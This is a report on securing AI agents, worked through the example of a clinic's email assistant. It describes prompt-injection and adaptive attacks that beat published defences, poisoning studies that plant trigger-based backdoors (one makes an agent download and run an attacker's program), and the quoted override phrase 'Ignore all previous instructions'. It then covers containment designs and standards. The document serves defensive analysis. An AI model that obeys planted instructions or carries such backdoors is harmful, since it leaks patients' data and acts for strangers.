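Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Companies, as well as criminals and researchers, sometimes plant instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been prompting visiting AI agents to reveal local data and their operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said in December 2026 that it would stop.

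### Whether better training will solve it

A developer might reasonably cite the falling success rates as some evidence that these are early faults that training on enough attacks will remove. But a defence that stops past attacks may not stop what security researchers call an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and keeps adjusting.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues used software that refined each attack based on the result of the last, and recruited more than 500 people to attack by hand. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

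Defences based on training also failed. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, the attack worked in every case tested. Attacks also succeeded more than 95% of the time against defences that repeated the user's request or marked the trusted text. Separate programs that scan for injections did little better, although the strongest held the attack success rate to 71%. On a subset of the tests, the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario, compared with 69% for the attack software.

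Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing the clinic wouldn't have that score, but could practise on a copy of the clinic's original model, which is public, before sending anything. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attackers bypassed all eight defences tested, and notes that similar testing of agents that browse the web is still limited.

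Better training clearly lowers the success rate of attacks, which is useful, but it would solve the problem only if the rate became negligible for an attacker who can choose every word and try again after each failure. None of these results is close to that. A test also can't prove that a defence has reached that point because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, the most a test can do is fail to break it.

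### Poisoned training data

An outsider can also influence a model before anyone uses it. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents that teach the model a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter,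 and trained some of the smaller models on half or twice that amount as well. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. Souly and colleagues tested this by measuring the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable it was, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

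A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. One likely reason the extra text didn't help is that larger models learn more from each example. Clean documents also don't contain the trigger, so they give the model little reason to unlearn its response to the trigger.

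In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

Gibberish was a convenient choice because researchers can measure it without any further training. In security terms, making a model produce it is an attack on availability, since anyone who knew the trigger could spoil the model's answers. The experiment did not show that 250 documents could make a model leak records or follow a stranger's orders, or that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.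 Souly and colleagues also placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the questions of harmful actions and survival in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

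The backdoor survived in the largest model. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, that model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Such a path could appear in a user's ordinary request, so the attacker wouldn't need to send anything. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software update, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact.

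These attacks used far more poisoned data than the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They didn't try the smaller amounts with the more effective file-path trigger. So 250 documents may be enough for a crude effect, but that doesn't show that the same number would be enough to take over an agent.

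Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), about 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Clean training on human preferences then deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged. The difference may be that preference training deals directly with harmful requests, but not with the file path and command in Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

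Poisoning is a less immediate danger to the clinic than prompt injection, which takes one email and no advance planning. If the clinic's letters quote the messages they answer, an outsider could get text into its fine-tuning data, but would have to send many such messages before the clinic collected the data. The model could also have come with a backdoor from its original training, which the clinic can't inspect. Ordinary quality tests wouldn't reveal it. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The researchers suggest checking an agent's actions before they take effect, because the harmful command has to appear at that point whatever triggered it.

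## Treating a language model as a component that can be compromised

Checking an agent's actions before they take effect doesn't depend on the model behaving properly. Rao and colleagues' advice to treat AI systems as software that attackers can compromise applies the same principle to the whole system.

Attackers eventually get into much of the software they can reach, and a system built on a language model is software of this kind. When a break-in is likely, planning for one limits the damage better than relying on keeping attackers out. Security engineers call this approach "assume breach" and usually combine it with least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. A risk assessment should therefore report both how often the model resists attacks and what an attacker could do after taking control of it.

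### How far the comparison with other software holds

Long experience supports the first premise. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, cite an estimate that professional code contains 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 400,000 lines has 6,000 to 20,000 bugs, and an attacker may need only one. NASA reduced the rate in a program of that size to about 0.01 per thousand lines, or four bugs, but this cost about $30 million a year, which few other organisations can afford.

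Still, engineers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaw by changing the design. About 70% of reported vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors, which let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory that should be out of reach. Decades of defences failed to eliminate these errors from programs written in C and C++, but newer languages such as Rust and Go prevent most of them. The argument should therefore rest on the weaker premise that nobody should rely on a system having no exploitable flaws left.

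The second premise is obviously true of the clinic's mail server and search tool, but less obviously true of the model itself. Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection to memory corruption because in both, a system treats an attacker's data as instructions. They note that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

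One objection is that a model's flaw has no line of code to correct. When a programmer fixes a mail server, everyone who installs the patch is safe from that attack, whereas retraining a model only makes an attack less likely to work. This also makes it harder to decide when to publish the flaw. But it is a reason to accept the third premise, because a defender who can't remove a flaw can still limit its consequences.

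Because models behave probabilistically, the same malicious email might fail nine times and work the tenth. Another objection is that this makes it odd to call the system either secure or compromised, but an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable attack. If better training cut the success rate by 90%, the attacker would need about ten times as many emails, which a simple script could send.

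Khlaaf gives a further reason not to treat an attack success rate like a machine's failure rate. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component fails because its failures are random, but software fails because of how it was designed. Khlaaf therefore rejects using methods based on random failures for either software or AI. An attack success rate also depends on who wrote the attacks, so a clinic that measured 0.5% with one set of emails could find a much higher rate with another.

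A prompt injection doesn't change a model's weights, so its effect normally ends when the software clears the malicious text from the prompt. This makes a model easier to restore than a hacked server, where the intruder's program may survive a restart. The advantage disappears if the agent stores text for later use. *SPA* (2026) shows that an injection can enter an agent's memory during one request and act during a later one. The clinic's assistant searches old correspondence, so a malicious email from March could affect a reply in June.

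Poisoned weights don't recover either, and tests may not reveal them. Williams-King and colleagues describe malicious programs that behave normally when they detect an analyst's test environment, and ransomware that does nothing on a computer with a Russian keyboard. A backdoored model can pass tests in much the same way. An assessment that assumes the model is compromised covers this case even if the clinic never finds the backdoor.

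Historical analogies can't prove that language models will follow the same course. Williams-King and colleagues write mostly about jailbreaks and safety training, and their preferred long-term solution is AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Their examples support the first two premises better than the third, which depends on whether containment works and what drawbacks it has.

### The clinic's assessment written in two ways

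A threat model starts with assets, the things worth protecting. The clinic's assets include its patients' letters, the model's weights, the clinic's email address and its ability to answer patients. The assessor then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from someone the clinic doesn't control to something it does. Every incoming email crosses one, and so did the downloaded model. Next, the assessor lists what an attacker can do. A stranger can send any number of emails, read the replies and practise on a copy of the original model, but can't log in to the server.

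An attacker's gains depend on what the assistant can do. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a guide for software developers, offers the rule of thumb that an injection can make an agent do anything a legitimate user's request could. A list of the assistant's tools therefore shows what harm an attacker could do. The clinic's assistant has all three parts of a combination that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies as especially dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

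The table compares a list of model behaviours, the kind of assessment a model card might contain, with a threat model of the same assistant.

| Part of the system | List of model behaviours | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | The model follows planted instructions in a small share of tests | A stranger controls the assistant and can use all its tools |
| Old letters | The model sometimes quotes the wrong patient's letter | One successful email can reach any letter in the archive |
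| Outgoing email | Some answers are wrong or rude | The attacker answers other patients' messages from the clinic's real address, perhaps asking for payment |
| Model weights | The model reproduces some training passages | Someone copies the weights and queries them without limit, or the downloaded model has a backdoor |
| Logs | No entry | The clinic can't find out which letters left or which patients to warn |
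| Recovery | No entry | Staff can't cope with the email when they switch the assistant off, or a malicious message is still in the archive when they restart it |

The list of behaviours and the threat model both include injected instructions and memorised letters. The threat model also includes payment fraud, stolen weights, a backdoor, missing logs and a failed recovery, which the list omits, and only the threat model shows how many letters an attacker could reach. Under the list, the language model would get the same score for resisting injection whether it could search 50,000 letters or none.

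Under this threat model, the clinic can also restrict which letters the assistant searches, record every search and reply in a log that the assistant can't alter, and practise switching the assistant off and answering email by hand. But a log that contains full replies is another collection of medical information that someone could steal, so it may be safer to record only which letter the assistant opened and where it sent the answer.

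### What a threat model leaves out

Khlaaf objects to using security methods as a general way of assessing AI. Threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings, but many AI harms are done by the system to its surroundings. The clinic's threat model has no entry for a wrong dose given in answer to an honest question, for worse replies to patients who write poor English, or for training on letters without consent. If the clinic replaced its list of behaviours with the threat model, it would miss the first two harms. Neither the list nor the threat model includes the third.

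Khlaaf also criticizes threat scoring, in which assessors use schemes such as DREAD and CVSS to give a vulnerability a number for its severity or likelihood. The scores are subjective, as the two different severity ratings for EchoLeak illustrate. They also rate individual vulnerabilities rather than the design as a whole. Assessors using such a scheme could rank prompt injection above a leaked password without asking why an email assistant needs to search every patient's letters.

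Khlaaf also thinks AI developers have misused the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces harmful output, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. The clinic could run a red-team exercise in the cybersecurity sense by having someone send a malicious email without warning staff. It could then time how long staff took to notice, stop the assistant and work out what it had sent.

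These criticisms are reasons not to rely on scores or jailbreak tests, but they aren't reasons to doubt the premises. Khlaaf accepts that an attacker can manipulate a model into causing harm. It is sensible to keep both columns of the clinic's table and add the harms that happen without an attacker. Khlaaf's complaint about scoring also supports part of the case for assuming compromise, because on both views assessors should look at the design before counting failures.

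### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Security engineers have often had to protect systems built on insecure foundations. Williams-King and colleagues give the example of the protocol that networks use to share routes for internet traffic. It doesn't verify who is announcing a route, and a mistake once sent domestic US traffic through China. Replacing the protocol would be very expensive, so one option is to build a secure layer on top of it. Designers of agents can similarly surround an unreliable model with ordinary software that limits what the model can do.

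*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six patterns that apply this principle with different degrees of strictness.

In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. If the clinic's model could only choose one of ten standard replies, a malicious email could at worst make it send the wrong one. The plan-then-execute pattern is more flexible, because the agent can use any of its tools but must choose the sequence of tool calls before reading untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to a manager, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the manager. A malicious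 calendar entry could change the text of the message but not the recipient.

The map-reduce pattern assigns a separate model to each document and restricts what that model can answer. For example, each model might report only whether a file is an invoice, so a malicious file could cause its own misclassification but couldn't affect the others. Context minimisation removes text that the agent no longer needs. A shop's chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database search, then delete the question before writing the answer, so instructions hidden in the question couldn't influence the price it quotes.

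The dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Suppose the agent needs to find an address in an email and send a message to it. The quarantined model finds the address, and ordinary software stores it under a label such as VAR. The privileged model then tells the software to send the message to VAR, without seeing the address. The software fills in the address only when it sends the message, so any instruction hidden in the address never reaches the model that controls the tools.

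In the sixth pattern, code-then-execute, the privileged model writes its plan as a computer program that can call tools and quarantined models.

Separation prevents a stranger's email from changing which actions the assistant takes, but the email can still affect what the reply says. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the dual-LLM pattern to an email assistant, they found that an injection could still make the quarantined model hide sensitive data in a draft, for instance in invisible characters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of such a leak. A quarantined model has access to an email and some private notes, a malicious instruction makes it quote the notes in its reply, and the planner sends the reply as planned.

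### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the two-model design with records of where each piece of data came from. If the clinic adopted it, a reply would go through these steps.

1. A planner model receives the clinic's standing instruction to answer new email and a description of the available tools. It sees no messages. It writes a short program to read a message, find letters about the sender, obtain a draft and send the draft to the sender.
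2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags the message as untrusted and tags each letter with the people who may read it.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the message and letters and writes a draft. If the message tells it to find another patient's records, it can't search for them.
4. The interpreter gives the draft the combined restrictions of everything the quarantined model read.
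5. Before sending, the interpreter compares the recipient with the tags. If another patient's letter has got in by mistake, it blocks the reply or asks a member of staff.

The tags protect the letters because the interpreter sets them and no model can change them. A stranger might persuade the quarantined model to call a private letter public, but that wouldn't change the letter's tag.

Researchers call this technique information-flow control. In an example from Microsoft, Alex's assistant reads a message from Priya with confidential sales figures and another from Marco, who wants to know them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. An answer based on both messages carries both restrictions, so only Alex may read it, and the assistant can't send it to Marco without asking Alex. This would prevent leaks caused by honest mistakes as well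 as by attacks.

Plans written in advance work less well when the right action depends on what a message says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time and hides untrusted text from the planner. In one example, a user asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if any contains a meeting request. The quarantined model first reports only "true" or "false", which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is "true", the quarantined model extracts the date and names into a variable that the planner can use but not read. The clinic could limit its quarantined model to "appointment", "prescription" or "other", and send anything marked "other" to staff.

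### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections. With its security policies on, FIDES allowed none, after the researchers excluded three cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

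| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Adding only the policies to the unprotected agent also stopped every attack but reduced completion to 42%. The policies therefore provided the security, and the hidden variables and second model recovered some of the lost usefulness. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, the advantage of FIDES over the agent with only the policies grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

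The loss was much smaller for office work, which included email and calendar tasks, than for banking. Only 5% of the office tasks required the agent to choose its actions after reading the data, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. The clinic's work may be closer to banking in this respect, because the patient's message determines what the assistant has to do.

The perfect security result has limits. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A clinic wouldn't know in advance where attacks would appear, so it could leave a field unprotected. The policies also don't stop an attacker from changing the wording of a summary, as long as the agent takes only permitted actions. Still, the result should hold up better than those for filters and trained resistance, because ordinary software enforces the rules and a cleverly worded email can't override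 them.

Adaptive attacks provide some direct evidence for this. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one defence outside the model and found that attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attackers adapted and 2.6% afterwards. In Nasr and colleagues' earlier tests, by contrast, adaptive attackers got past most of the defences. The newer experiment was small and set up differently, so it doesn't show how much safer defences outside the model are.

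CaMeL adds the most overhead when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of CaMeL's creators, adapted it for this kind of work in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their planner writes a program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner covering the page. These programs used 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

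The researchers report that the protected agent retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 57% within five attempts, but only 28% on the first. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

The planner's program prevented attackers from adding new actions, but they could still influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. The researchers had left out the security policies that CaMeL normally uses to restrict data, because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Sending an email has a fixed meaning, so the clinic's assistant is easier to protect.

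Outside tests are less encouraging. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced the success rate of newly generated attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the test had only about 40 cases. Still, a developer whose agent can't do much damage might reasonably prefer the filter.

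*INFUSE* (2026) found no clear security benefit from a CaMeL-style control or from Progent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. The researchers tested each control on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task per model. Progent also cut task completion by 64–75% on three of the four models for which they measured it. The researchers had adapted both controls for agents that run shell commands, and they limit their conclusion to those versions. A single shell command can read, change or send almost anything, so a useful policy is much harder to write for a shell than for a tool that only books appointments.

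Developers also have to specify what form each tool's output will take, because CaMeL's planner writes its program before seeing any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the researchers had to add this information to every tool description before the agents could do reasonably well. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools, which seems right for the clinic's three or four tools.

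### Information-flow control in Microsoft's products

Microsoft began offering information-flow control to developers in 2026. Its May blog post, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, announced that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support for information-flow control, and GitHub can label the data it supplies to other companies' agents.

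Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker submits a public report containing an instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. When the agent reads the report, the software marks everything in the current run as untrusted. If the model follows the instruction and opens the file, the software also marks the run as private. When the model then tries to post a public comment, the software blocks it or asks a person for approval, so the passwords remain secret even though the attacker has fooled the model.

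The software records the labels and policy decisions for each tool call, which would help the clinic investigate an incident. But the May release treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If the clinic forgot to label the tool that opens attachments, a stranger's PDF would count as trusted. Microsoft acknowledges this risk and asks developers whether the default should change.

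Labels can also be wrong for a particular organisation. GitHub's labels treat files and reports from private projects as private and trusted, on the reasonable assumption that outsiders can't write there. Treating private messages as trusted would be a mistake in a clinic's inbox, which is full of messages from people nobody has checked.

### Whether useful agents need broad access

One objection to least privilege is that it removes the reason for using a language model, because people want an assistant that can handle requests nobody planned for, and such an assistant needs access to many tools and files. The fall in task completion from 84% to 50% shows that this objection is serious. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also cites a benchmark of more open-ended tasks on which CaMeL, Progent and a similar system had trouble assigning suitable policies and blocked too much legitimate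 work.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept the objection for general-purpose agents, which they think are unlikely to offer reliable security while they depend on the current class of language models. They propose building agents for particular jobs, with narrower access and a suitable combination of patterns. Human approval can allow some exceptions, but tired people approve things they shouldn't, so developers should save it for the few actions that need it.

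Less restrictive rules may also be enough. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that let agents work freely with untrusted data and block only specific dangerous uses of it. An agent that summarises public web pages for its user might need very few restrictions. The third premise therefore holds best for agents that can do serious damage and whose work is predictable, since containing them prevents more harm and interferes less with their work.

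The clinic's assistant fits that description. It acts for whoever sent the message, so it should have only that person's access to the records. Ordinary software could authenticate the sender's address, match it to a patient and let the assistant search only that patient's letters. It could also ensure that the reply goes only to that address. A stranger's email could still fool the model, but the model could not find any other patient's letters. Messages from relatives, pharmacies and unknown addresses would go to staff, so the assistant would save less time.

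An attacker who has broken into a patient's email account would still receive that patient's information, and the assistant could still give bad advice. The search restriction also doesn't cover the letters the clinic used for fine-tuning. The model may have memorised parts of any patient's letter, and access controls on the archive can't stop it from repeating them. To apply least privilege to these letters, the clinic would have had to decide before fine-tuning which ones the model needed.

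## Security-first development

Security-first development deals with privacy and security problems from the start, while they are still easy to fix. For example, a developer can quickly leave a private letter out of the fine-tuning data, but removing it from a finished model usually means training the model again. Security-first development applies "secure by design", an approach that CISA and partner agencies in other countries set out for software makers in 2023. The agencies asked companies to treat their customers' security as a core business requirement and to ship products with the protections already switched on.

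Testing before release differs from security-first development because it looks for flaws in something that already exists. Suppose a tester found, a week before launch, that a stranger's email could make a clinic's AI assistant search any patient's letters. The clinic could postpone the launch or add a filter that catches some attacks. If it had considered the problem at the design stage, it could have restricted each search to the sender's own letters. It would still need tests, since designers make mistakes.

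### Whether NIST puts security first

Rao and colleagues credit NIST with advocating security-first and privacy-first approaches. They cite its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and a 2024 companion profile that applies the framework to generative AI.

NIST lists security as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as fairness and explainability, and tells organisations to balance them according to how they will use the system. It calls a highly secure but unfair system undesirable. NIST does ask organisations to foster a "safety-first mindset" from design to use, but it distinguishes safety from security and defines safety as not endangering life, health, property or the environment.

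The two documents support many of the practices Rao and colleagues have in mind. The framework calls for organisations to evaluate and document security as well as privacy risk, and to have arrangements for sharing information. NIST's 2024 profile suggests threat modelling and assigns it to the people who design AI systems, which is close to security-first in practice. It also suggests testing systems with prompt injection and data poisoning, checking that fine-tuning hasn't weakened any security controls, and testing suppliers' components for malware.

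For detailed engineering advice, the framework refers readers to other NIST publications, including the Secure Software Development Framework, of which NIST has since drafted version 1.2. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, would be a better citation for security-first AI. Its second principle is to design an AI system for security as well as functionality and performance.

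### Controls from design to disposal

The ETSI standard groups its 13 principles by stage of a system's life. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. By ETSI's definitions, the clinic is a developer because it adapted a model, a system operator because it runs one, and a data custodian because it controls the letters. It would therefore have to meet nearly all the requirements itself.

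The first ones apply before anyone builds anything. A developer has to assess the security risks while deciding whether to create the system, and manage the risk from functions the system doesn't need. If the clinic needed a model only for text but downloaded one that also reads images, a stranger could also hide instructions in a picture attached to an email.

Vetting the training data comes next. Nobody can read every document in a large training set, so developers mostly choose their sources and filter what they collect. ETSI expects some poisoned text to get through and says developers will probably discover it after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public data came from and how they used it, and recommends recording at least each page's address and the time they copied it. These records don't prevent poisoning, but if a researcher reports that someone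 planted malicious text on a website between March and May, a developer can use them to check whether it copied the site in those months. The clinic could similarly record which of its letters quote messages from outsiders.

Developers who release a model should publish a cryptographic hash of each component, a short fingerprint that anyone who downloads the file can recompute and compare. A hash doesn't protect against an attacker who can replace both it and the file, so a digital signature is safer. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and other people check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model.

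Opening some model files can compromise a computer. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as the file loads. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that would give an attacker remote control of a computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file. The attackers had used an unusual form of compression and put the malicious commands at the start of a broken file, so the commands ran before loading failed. Better scanning might catch the next such file, but the safetensors format removes the problem because it stores only the model's numbers and a description of them, with no place for commands.

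ETSI also requires an inventory of everything the system depends on, which software companies call a software bill of materials. The clinic's would include the downloaded model and its version, the fine-tuned weights, the program that runs them, the email connection and the code libraries each program uses. When someone announces a flaw in one of those libraries, the clinic can check the list instead of searching the server.

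One requirement is that an operator who chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it, and share this documentation with users. Only about 2% of the model cards in Rao and colleagues' snapshot had a risk section that they could analyse, so the rule would probably apply to a large share of the models on Hugging Face. It puts the work on whoever downloads the model, which seems unfair when the uploader knows more. But it also makes well-documented models less work to adopt, which would give uploaders a reason to fill in the card.

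During training, developers have to keep non-public data in separate environments with restricted access. The clinic should fine-tune the model on a different machine from the one that answers email, and delete the training copy of the letters afterwards. Otherwise an intruder could bypass the assistant's search restrictions by finding a forgotten copy of the letters.

Once the model is running, its interface needs limits. ETSI gives the example of capping how quickly outsiders can query the model, which makes it harder to reverse engineer. The clinic could limit its replies to ten emails a day from any one address. If a prompt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of extracting a passage, an attacker would have about a 1% chance of success each day and a 63% chance after 100 days, or 1,000 attempts. Someone with 100 email addresses could make those 1,000 attempts in a day, so the clinic would also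 need to limit its total replies to unknown senders. It should never send out the model's token probabilities, which make membership inference much easier.

ETSI requires developers to test models for security before releasing them. It also requires users of released models to rerun the evaluations. Developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

The standard also requires the developer to have and test an incident management plan and a recovery plan. The system must log what it and its users do, and operators should be able to restore a version known to be good. NIST adds that organisations should rehearse their plans for incidents involving suppliers' AI, and that the fallback may be manual work. A single page could be enough for the clinic if it named who can switch the assistant off, where the last good copy is and which staff will answer the email in the meantime.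 When the clinic retires the model, it has to delete the weights as carefully as it would delete medical records.

### Who has to follow these rules

NIST is writing more specific guidance, but slowly. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, was released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST took comments until the end of January 2026 and produced a report on a workshop held that month to inform the next draft. According to the report, participants discussed attacks on AI and whether the profile could stay stable over time.

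The other project is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. Each overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including assistants built on language models, single agents and groups of agents. NIST replaced "AI" in the project's name in October 2026 to comply with an executive order requiring US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The most recent text on the project's page is an outline that NIST (2026) issued in January for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The page has no published draft of either overlay that would suit the clinic's assistant.

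In January 2025, the UK government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI that, like ETSI's standard, has 13 principles. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that the standard builds on that code and on earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as the first global one to set minimum security requirements for the whole life of an AI system.

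The European Union has gone further and made some security duties law. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025. Those that sign it must protect weights they haven't released and state which attackers they intend to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The security commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

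| Document | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework and generative AI profile | Published in 2023 and 2024 | Nobody |
| Megas and colleagues' Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Nobody |
| NIST's control overlays | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Nobody; NIST lets organisations borrow as much or as little as they like |
| UK code of practice | Published in January 2025 | Nobody |
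| ETSI's standard | Adopted in December 2025 | National standards bodies had to publish or endorse it by 30 September 2026; companies only if a contract or a law requires it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In application since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Companies that choose to sign it |

The word "shall" in ETSI's standard therefore has no legal force by itself. A European standard can gain legal force if EU law refers to it, but EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation in its entry for this one, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A hospital group could still write the standard into its contracts, and its suppliers would then have to comply or lose the business.

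Most Hugging Face uploaders and the clinic therefore have no AI-specific security duty under any of these documents. The clinic does have duties under data protection law because of what is in the letters.

### Protecting the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without limits, remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, and search it for memorised text. RAND, an American research organisation, published a report in 2024 on how developers could prevent the theft of weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. RAND groups attackers by their resources and defines five security levels, each based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

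- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take whatever opportunities they find.
- SL3: organised criminal groups and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of the most capable state hacking organisations.
- SL5: the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

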